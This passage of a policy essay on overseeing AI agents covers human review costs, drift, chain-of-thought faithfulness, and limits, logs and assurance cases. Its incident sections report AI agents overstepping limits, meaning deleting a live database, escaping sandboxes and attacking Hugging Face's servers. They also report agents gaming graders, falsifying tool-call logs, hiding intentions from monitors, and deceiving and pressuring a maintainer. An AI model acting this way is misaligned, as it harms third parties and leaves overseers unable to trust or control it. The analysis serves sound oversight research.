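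Better AI has not removed this problem. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, with small checks by humans. Combinations of humans and AI again did better than humans alone, by 0.53. Where the experiments also tested the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results.

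Sometimes people lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

This pattern is inconvenient for lawmakers because human approval seems to improve results most on tasks where the AI is weaker than the person, and there will be fewer of those tasks as AI improves. But these studies measure average performance. A reviewer who makes a few extra small mistakes but prevents one disaster may be worth having even if average accuracy falls, and experiments that include no disasters cannot measure that benefit.

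### What review is worth to the shop

In the earlier example, the refund system paid 200 refunds an hour for six and a half hours. Of these 1,300 refunds, 65 were wrong, costing €40 each and €2,600 in total. The loss would have been €780 if reviewers had caught 70% of the wrong refunds before payment, and €2,340 if they had caught 10%.

Reviewing 1,300 requests at four minutes each takes nearly 87 hours. A shop with 14 reviewers could keep up, but a single reviewer working eight hours a day would need almost 11 days, and honest customers would be waiting for their money. Reviewers also stop some correct refunds. Assume that careful reviewers wrongly stop 2% of correct refunds, so about 25 customers lose €40 each, and that wages are €20 an hour. Assume also that a reviewer who spends two seconds on each request catches 10% of the errors and stops no correct refunds.

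| | Nobody reviews | Careful reviewers | Rushed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds still paid | €2,600 | €780 | €2,340 |
| Correct refunds wrongly stopped | €0 | €1,000 | €0 |
| Wages | €0 | €1,730 | €14 |
| Total | €2,600 | €3,510 | €2,354 |

On these invented figures, careful review costs more than it saves, and part of the cost falls on customers. Careful reviewers stop 3.5 wrong refunds in every 100 requests, so even without counting their wages, they do more harm than good if they also stop more than 3.5 correct ones. In Yan's study, the participants who reviewed every action refused 5.9% of the actions that the task required. At that rate, the shop's reviewers would stop more than five correct refunds in every 100 requests.

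Review is worth much more when errors are expensive or irreversible. If a wrong refund cost €400 and everything else stayed the same, careful reviewers would save €18,200 and cost about €2,730 in wages and correct refunds they stopped. But a shop whose refunds are €40 has a financial reason to prefer the rushed reviewer, especially if the law counts both kinds of review as human involvement.

### Where review works better

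Many of the experiments that found automation bias used people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Several of the nine paid online workers to make judgements they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies without the bias, experts did tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions found much less of it. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to check the advice may explain much of the bias. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is a reason not to rely on this, because its participants were professionals, though their decisions did not affect real applicants.

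*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, also gives some grounds for optimism. Doctors saw patients with or without help from an AI chatbot. The researchers could not reliably tell from the notes which doctors had used it, and saw no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. So the doctors apparently did not just copy the AI's text. This does not show that they would have caught its errors, however, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced similar notes.

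Organisations can also change how they use reviewers. The refund shop has several options.

It could review only the consequential cases. Suppose the 130 largest refunds account for half of the €2,600 loss. Reviewing them would take less than nine hours and cost about €170 in wages, and catching 70% of the errors would save €910. OpenAI follows a similar principle with Codex. Its *Running Codex safely* says that low-risk everyday actions should be "frictionless" and riskier ones should stop for review. Salerno and colleagues recommend making consequential actions easier to review and showing users whether they can undo them. This approach fails when the system wrongly classes an action as minor, because no person then reviews it.

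The shop could instead check a random sample. One employee who checks 15 refunds an hour and catches 70% of errors would find a wrong refund only about once every two hours, so she would recover little money. But if a fault made every refund wrong, she would find about ten in the first hour and could have the system stopped. Sampling mainly helps the shop detect widespread faults sooner, and it delays only the customers whose requests are sampled.

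Reviewers could also form their own judgement before they see the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an experiment that compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. They deferred far less than the radiologists did, but the tasks and people were so different that the order may not explain the gap. Deciding first takes as long as doing the work by hand, so the shop might do it only for the sample. This would also keep the employees in practice. Bainbridge made a similar suggestion for plant operators, that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift.

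Finally, the shop could divide the work according to what the model and the employee each do well, with the model matching parcels to orders and the employee judging the photographs. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that divided tasks this way did better than those that did not, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish the cause. Anthropic found that users most often interrupt its coding agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), which an approval button does not let them do.

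### The person who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot change the outcome may still be held responsible for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation.

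One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation when designers had built the confusing control room and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

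People who approve a system's actions without a meaningful choice seem to notice how little they control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system that could crash a drone. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less as if they had caused the crash, than those with one. An employee who feels this way about approving refunds has little reason to check them closely, so an approval step that offers no real choice may cause the inattention the employee is later blamed for.

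Regulators can hold a firm responsible for what its employees approve. Reed and colleagues leave it to the regulated firm to prevent rubber-stamping, and British regulators fined Citigroup over its trader's mistaken order. But a fined firm can still dismiss the employee and leave the software unchanged.

### Exempting advisory systems

A law that exempts every system with a human approver would let the refund shop avoid its duties for €14 in wages. Requiring the approver to have information, competence, time and authority is better, but the radiologists had most of these and still followed wrong advice. An exemption should therefore also depend on evidence that the approver catches errors. Green similarly proposes requiring government agencies to publish evidence that their planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they use an algorithm for important decisions.

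A company could gather such evidence by planting a few cases with known errors among the real ones, as Anthropic did. Ten such errors would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 70% of errors from one who catches 10%. The company should also plant correct cases and count how many the reviewer overturns, because otherwise an employee who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It should use planted errors sparingly, because Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate, and reviewers who learn to expect test cases may behave differently on ordinary days.

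An exemption for approval can also discourage better forms of review. If the shop samples payments and reviews only the largest, most refunds still go out without human approval, so the system remains self-executive. If one exhausted employee clicks through all 1,300, the system counts as advisory. A law based only on whether a person approved each decision would favour the second arrangement, although the first is more likely to catch a fault.

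Lawmakers may have reasons to require a human decision even where it makes the results less accurate. Green cites the argument that justice in an individual case requires human judgement when the decision involves ethics and context, and people tend to find decisions by machines less fair. These are good reasons to have a judge decide on a prison sentence, but they are separate from safety. Even where the law requires a human decision to show people respect, the operator should still have alarms, limits and a way to stop the system.

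## How well can operators understand and stop AI agents today?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Later that month, agents that a British government institute was testing tried to deceive strangers on the internet for about three days before the institute noticed. Both organisations know far more about AI agents than a typical business does. They began shutting the agents down soon after they saw what was happening, so operators today seem to be better at stopping agents than at detecting harmful behaviour.

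### The agent's cycle

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model only writes text. The program carries out whatever the text requests and adds the result to what the model reads next. If the refund shop's manager tells an agent to clear the backlog of requests, the cycle runs roughly like this:

1. The model reads its instructions and the record of everything so far, and writes a plan, such as dealing with the oldest request first.
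2. It writes a tool call, for example a query to the courier's database about one parcel.
3. The program executes the call and returns the result: the parcel never arrived.
4. The model reads the result and either writes another call, such as a payment to the customer, or declares the task finished.

The operator can restrict the agent before it starts by choosing its tools, accounts and budget. Once it is running, the best place to intervene is between steps 2 and 3, when the call exists as text but has had no effect. A person can then approve the call, or an automated check can block it. After step 3, the operator can only read the log and try to undo the damage. The operator can also end the program at any time, but this may leave work half done. For example, the agent may have e-mailed a customer to promise a refund but not yet sent the money.

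Operators can't always tell what a call will do by reading it. A query about a parcel is easy to judge, but many agents can also write and run their own programs. A single call may start 200 lines of code whose effects depend on what the code finds. Agents can also start other agents, each with its own cycle, so one person may have to watch dozens of logs.

### Behavioural drift

An agent's behaviour can change even if nobody retrains its model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and colleagues, 2026) calls this "runtime behavioural drift". Reed and colleagues explain that accumulated interaction shifts how the agent operates. The shop's agent, for example, might keep notes on past cases. If it writes "customers from this postcode often claim falsely" after two bad experiences, it will read that note before every later case, and its refusals may change even though the model is the same one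 the shop tested.

Drift creates a legal problem as well as a practical one. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system complies. Nannini and colleagues argue that adaptive behaviour is part of the design if the provider anticipated it, tested it, documented it and assessed its risks. Drift that nobody anticipated is the hardest case. If a hiring agent's notes gradually lead it to reject most applicants with career breaks, there may be no clear point at which it became a different system. Nannini and colleagues say that a provider cannot measure a substantial modification without defining which parts of the agent's running state, such as its memory, count as part of the system.

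There is little evidence on how fast agents drift. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) cites a study by Rath that simulated 847 workflows. In the simulations, drift reduced the task success rate by 42%. It typically set in after 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. A busy agent could reach 73 interactions in a morning. The figures depend on how Rath modelled drift, so they may not hold for agents in real businesses.

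Both works detect drift partly by comparing which tools an agent uses now with which it used before. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard formula for comparing two distributions:

D = Σ (share now) × ln(share now ÷ share before)

The sum runs over all the tools. Suppose the shop's agent used to make 70% of its calls to look up orders, 20% to write e-mails and 10% to pay refunds, and the shares are now 50%, 20% and 30%. Then D is about 0.16, while an unchanged mix would give zero. An alarm set at 0.1, for example, would alert staff to the change but not show its cause, and a wave of returns after Christmas could also set it off. It would not go off if the agent kept the same mix of calls but started paying refunds to the wrong people.

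### Does written reasoning show why a model acts?

Current models usually write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it can help an operator understand why an agent did something, but it may leave out what influenced the model.

Barez and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that people should not treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation without further tests. About a quarter of the recent papers on chains of thought that they examined treated it as one. Part of their evidence comes from experiments that change the question in ways that should not affect the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), for instance, steered models towards particular answers to multiple-choice questions by showing examples in which the right answer was always (A) or by having the user suggest an answer. The models often followed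 these cues and wrote plausible arguments that almost never mentioned them. The largest fall in accuracy, 36 percentage points, came when the user suggested an answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked newer models each question twice, once with a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

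The problem has not disappeared in newer models. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode that Anthropic reported in 2026. Evidence from inside the model indicated that it was working out how to hide its actions from the software grading it, but its written reasoning contained nothing about this. Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

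Reed and colleagues cite Barez and colleagues for the view that a model's explanation has "no necessary connection with the truth". That is correct, but it could lead operators to ignore useful evidence. In the experiments, the models could follow a hint without mentioning it. But a model that works on a difficult task for days probably has to write down much of its plan to keep track of it. If that plan includes breaking into a server, a monitor that reads the text has a good chance of finding it. Written reasoning can therefore help operators detect misbehavior, even if it doesn't reliably explain what the model does. Because models can leave things out, a clean chain of thought does not prove that an agent is behaving well.

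### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about the project on X. The agent had permission to change the live database, and Lemkin was relying on written instructions to prevent this. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without asking him. It deleted the database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

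Lemkin learned of the deletion only afterwards. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked". The model may have produced this explanation because it is the kind a person might give, so it is not evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

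Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating customers' development databases from their live ones. This separation prevents an agent working on the application from deleting live data, however it interprets its instructions.

Lemkin could have stopped the agent at any moment, so the incident was neither a local nor a general loss of control in Scherer's sense. But an off-switch is of little use against a command that takes effect in seconds. Better permissions would have prevented the harm, and setting them would not have required understanding the model.

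### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had taken more precautions in the tests that led to the incident of July 2026. It was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet. They were meant to work separately, but they could all reach the same internal service for installing software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its products to find out the most the models could do.

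The agents found ways to use the shared service to exchange messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that took part in these exchanges between July 8 and 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI invited them to investigate but did not pay them.

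The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours, the agents had found out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring software would also check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version didn't check how the agents got their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

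OpenAI's technical report describes several missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The people leading that response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was, and by the next day the agents were back on the internet.

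Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys for other systems, and copied some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know who was running it. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

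OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It began investigating only on July 19, after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, and connected that activity to the attack a day later. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs shortly after the investigation began. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible, but it found and shut down one more version on July 29.

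This is the best candidate among recent incidents for a local loss of control, though an imperfect one, because OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time. It did lose the ability to confine the agents, which was the control it was relying on, and it did not know this for eleven days. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, could at least see that something was wrong. The loss was not general, because Hugging Face could still lock the agents out and OpenAI could still shut them down.

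### What the records of the attack revealed

The incident also tested how much operators can learn from an agent's records. The agents' written reasoning was remarkably frank. One agent noted that using another company's systems was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI had not been monitoring written reasoning during these tests. It later ran its current monitoring on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI knew by then what the attack looked like and had used that knowledge to improve its monitoring. A monitor might do worse on a new kind of attack, or with a model that writes less openly.

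Agents have sometimes falsified the logs of their actions, which ought to be more reliable than their reasoning because the surrounding program records them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of those they examined, in which the log of a tool call showed one command while the agent ran another. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the two accounts refer to different records.

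The agents were mostly trying to fool the scoring software, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But a false entry written to fool software misleads an operator just as much as one written to fool people.

Even accurate logs can be too long to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Most of the transcripts were also missing small parts of the agent's activity. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI agents that read the material for them. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They also made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved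 in the attack, Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

Hugging Face had more success with a smaller investigation. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. It then switched to an openly available model on its own computers. An operator who plans to use AI to investigate an agent should therefore check in advance that the model won't refuse the requests.

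The agents that carried out the attack were running in tests, but AI companies also use agents for everyday work. OpenAI says it was monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents before the incident. It now also requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents much more freedom. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models trained to behave well would not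 need this instruction.

In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations or otherwise outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

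The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that some actions had limited effects and that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the agents' actions were not being monitored in real time.

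AISI did not lose control in Scherer's sense, locally or generally. The agents did not break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's systems, and staff were able to stop them. The failure was in the other half of assurance, understanding the agents. Staff took about three days to detect the problem and an hour to stop the agents, so a faster off-switch would have made almost no difference.

In its first report, AISI was not certain whether the agent knew its targets were real people or thought they were part of a fictional exercise, and its early analysis had mixed results. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which re-examined why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. The answer affects what an operator should do, because an agent that mistook real people for fictional ones might need clearer information about its surroundings, while one that knew they were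 real would need tighter restrictions or different training.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour. Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened containment and monitoring.

### Excessive permissions or a limit on assurance?

One explanation for these incidents is that people gave agents too much freedom and did not watch them. Lemkin's agent could write to a live database. AISI's could use the whole internet, and in some runs the prompt wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and did not act on the warnings from May and June. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three more incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real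 systems after an error in an outside company's test environment connected the models to the internet.

OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. The instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that the automated check it offers with its coding agent would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If ordinary safeguards work this well, the incident reflects how OpenAI ran its tests more than a limit on what operators can do.

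But a factor of 100 may not be enough when there are so many agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them. If 700 joined the attack, a hundredth of that would still be seven, and it took only one agent to find the login details that others went on to use. (This is a crude calculation, since agents that joined influenced each other.)

The other reading is that operators cannot predict what capable agents will do, so they cannot tell which permissions are excessive. OpenAI thought its sandboxes were isolated, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. AISI says it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some of AISI's agents also went beyond the task even when they had correct instructions and could have solved it as intended.

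The deleted database fits the first reading almost completely. Any competent administrator could have said beforehand that an experimental agent should not have write access to live data. AISI's case is mixed, because open internet access looks careless now but was common practice in such tests. The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest evidence that assurance has a limit, because OpenAI had imposed the right kind of restriction and it failed. But somebody had seen the warning signs six weeks earlier, so better monitoring might have made up for much of what OpenAI could not predict.

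An ordinary business, such as the refund shop, is in a different position from either organisation. Its agent has an easier task and less time to work on it, and would normally run with the developer's safeguards on. But the shop has no security team to notice unusual traffic, so it would probably depend on its supplier or customers to tell it that something was wrong.

### What tests without safeguards can show

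OpenAI and AISI switched safeguards off to measure the most a model can do. Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs when people use the same model with its safeguards on. AISI says it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot yet tell how likely they are elsewhere.

The results are still relevant outside the laboratory. Developers themselves run powerful models in such conditions, which is how Hugging Face was harmed. Criminals can also choose models without effective safeguards. Some misconduct has also happened in ordinary use. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software project to make him change his mind after he rejected its code. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies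 to log such cases and have independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones.

It is unclear whether newer models behave better. eWeek reports that in one set of simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with an earlier Mythos model. But in September AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than the company's previous models did. Even a clear improvement in simulations would be hard to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

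The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international group of experts, concluded that current systems were not capable of escaping human control so completely that people would have no clear way to regain it, but that they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The attack on Hugging Face five months later is evidence of that improvement. Hundreds of agents kept up a coordinated operation for days, and on July 19 agents gained full administrative access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. But the agents were still running on computers that people could switch off. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen login details, some of the remaining agents mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and waited for the service to come back.

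## What can be required of a system that acts on its own?

An operator who cannot predict what an AI agent will do can still limit in advance what it can do. The refund shop doesn't need to know why its agent might pay one customer forty times, as long as the payment service blocks the second payment. Requiring limits like this is the simplest duty a law could impose. Other duties would make faults easier to notice, require evidence before the system starts work, or settle who pays for the damage. A law could also bar the system from some tasks.

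### Limits on action

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) contains some of the most detailed official advice on limiting what agents can do. Published by IMDA, the country's telecoms and media regulator, it recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and no more authority than the person it works for. The surrounding software should enforce these limits, because an agent may fail to follow a written instruction, as Jason Lemkin found when Replit's agent deleted his database.

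Restricting an agent's permissions gives the operator more control. It doesn't show staff what the agent is doing, but it limits the harm the agent can do without their knowledge. It also makes the agent less useful. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a robot gripper that works beside people. If engineers permanently limit its speed and force, it becomes safer but worse at its job. They could instead make it slow down only when somebody is near, but then they would have to show that it recognises people reliably. The shop has a similar choice, since a flat limit of €100 per refund is easier to check than one that depends on how honest the customer seems.

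Spending caps work only against faults that push spending above the cap. In the running example, the agent pays 200 refunds an hour at €40 each, or €8,000 an hour. If a fault made it pay ten times as many, the shop would pay out €520,000 in the six and a half hours that staff need to notice and stop it. A rule that suspends payments once they reach €10,000 in an hour would stop the agent after seven and a half minutes. But if the agent paid the usual 200 refunds an hour, all to the wrong people, the total would never reach the cap.

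Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a tighter cap for the agent that runs its payroll, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer, and separate hardware blocks anything above that amount. This suits payroll because the company knows roughly what it owes. A shop cannot know how many customers will return goods next month, so its cap must be looser.

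Another option is to delay payments so that staff can cancel them. If money leaves the shop's account 24 hours after the agent's decision, and staff notice a fault within six hours, they can cancel every wrong refund from that period. The loss falls from €2,600 to nothing, but every honest customer waits an extra day. The delay only helps if someone checks the payments before the money leaves.

Dayos, a company that automates office work, set limits for its AI agent based mainly on reversibility. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos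 says the new system saves it $121,000 a year in licences, but the case study gives no error rates.

IMDA also wants a person to approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications, which is nearly everything a refund agent does. Applied literally, this advice would again create so many requests that human approval becomes unreliable. Elsewhere IMDA mentions requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, which is more workable.

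Limits fail when an agent finds a way around them, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their sandboxes, but they can also fail when every agent stays within its permissions. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. The customer is promised a refund but doesn't receive it, and someone checking either agent alone might find nothing wrong.

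### How long a record is long enough?

An operator can start with tight limits and relax them as the agent proves reliable. IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually for this reason, but a duty to do so would need to specify how much experience is enough.

If an agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 3 ÷ *p*. To be reasonably confident that the agent makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 cases, the shop therefore needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error. An employee who checks 15 cases an hour would need 200 hours, or 25 working days. If the employee catches only 70% of errors, the shop needs about 4,300 cases.

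That is practical for refunds, but for an error that must not happen more than once in a million cases, the shop would need three million cases without an error. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic because a model tends to repeat the same mistake. The record applies only to the same model doing the same kind of work. A thousand good decisions about €20 refunds are little evidence of how the agent will handle a €2,000 refund, and if the supplier replaces the model every month, the agent may never finish its probation. IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which changes require a new review. A shop that rents its agent can do this only if the supplier has to announce changes.

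### Logs, alerts and stopping

Logs help operators understand what an agent did, and are most useful if they also record on whose authority it acted. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent, and keeping a central list of all agents and their permissions. Businesses could then find and remove forgotten agents, as Knight Capital should have done with its old trading code. Identities are less useful against an agent that uses stolen login details, as some agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

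The transcripts from that attack also included falsified tool calls, so an agent should not be able to write to the log that staff rely on. Terminal 3 records its payroll agent's actions, including blocked ones, in a separate log designed to reveal tampering. Such logs cost money to store and may contain a lot of personal data.

Reed and colleagues point out that evidence an operator gathers for one regulator may prove that it broke another regulator's rules. If a bank finds bias through monitoring that its financial regulator required, it may also have to answer for that bias under data protection law and the AI Act. Regulators can make firms less tempted to avoid looking for problems by treating them more leniently when they report their own failures. The UK's data protection regulator says it takes such reporting into account.

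An alert shortens the time to detect a fault only if someone responds, and Citigroup's staff left hundreds of alerts unanswered. IMDA therefore recommends that, as a safe default, the software refuse an action if the people who should approve it are unreachable. This would solve the shop's problem with requests that arrive at night, because they would wait until morning.

A regulator could require operators to practise using a stop button as well as to have one, since having one is easy and proves little. On a quiet afternoon, an engineer could make the shop's agent refuse a batch of test orders without telling the staff, then measure how long they take to notice and how long they take to stop it. The loss formula uses both times, and the shop would otherwise have to guess them. The drill would also show what happens to half-finished work, such as a refund that the agent has promised but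 not paid.

An AI system is much easier to stop if there is a fallback. The agent handles 2,000 requests in a ten-hour day and an employee handles 150, so if the shop has one employee and switches the agent off for a day, that employee is left with a backlog of more than twelve days' work. As a fallback, the shop might decide beforehand to pay all refunds below €20 without assessment during an outage and accept some fraud. A fallback matters even more where stopping the system is itself dangerous.

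The lack of a fallback may also discourage people from looking for faults, because a business that cannot operate without its agent has a strong motive not to find a reason to suspend it. The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems will require an organisation to suspend a system when it has reason to think the system may pose a risk. Reed and colleagues regard this obligation as absolute, unlike most of the organisation's other duties under the Act.

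### An assurance case for the refund agent

A regulator could ask for all these measures and still not know whether together they are enough. An assurance case is meant to answer that question. Adler and Klaes, following an international engineering standard, define it as a claim about a system, an argument for that claim, and the evidence and assumptions on which the argument depends. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

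For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to decide refunds of up to €100 for this shop without approval. The shop could divide that claim into four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden surge in payments stops within minutes | A test in which engineers simulate a surge and the payment service blocks it | The agent has no other way to pay |
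| Staff notice within an hour if most refunds are wrong | Planted errors, and hourly checks of 15 refunds | Somebody does the checks at weekends too |
| The agent rarely refuses honest customers | Its results on 3,000 cases that staff decided independently | This season's requests resemble those cases |
| Staff can stop the agent and carry on without it | Recorded times from regular drills | Stopping it does not require the supplier's help |

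The argument has to include the reasons why these four claims support the main one, and here it could follow the loss formula. The first claim limits sudden increases in the amount lost per hour, and the second and fourth limit how long the loss lasts. The third covers customers who lose money they are entitled to, a harm that does not appear in the shop's accounts.

Setting out the argument makes it easier to find gaps. An auditor might notice that nothing in the table would prevent the agent from e-mailing one customer's address to another. The shop would then have to add a claim about personal data or remove the agent's access to addresses. Stating the assumptions also shows staff which claim to test again when an assumption fails, for example when the courier changes its tracking numbers and new requests no longer resemble the old cases.

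The shop cannot provide all the evidence itself. Adler and Klaes propose cases that fit together like building blocks. The supplier of a component makes claims that hold under stated assumptions, and the company that uses the component shows that the assumptions are true in its own setting. For example, a supplier might claim that its model reads delivery records correctly if they are in English, and the shop would have to check that its records are in English.

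An assurance case improves understanding of the agent before it starts work and checks that the agent can be controlled. It takes expert time to write and review, which would be a heavy burden for a shop whose refunds average €40. A regulator might reasonably accept one case from a supplier that serves a thousand shops, plus a page from each shop about its own settings.

### Safety cases for the most advanced models

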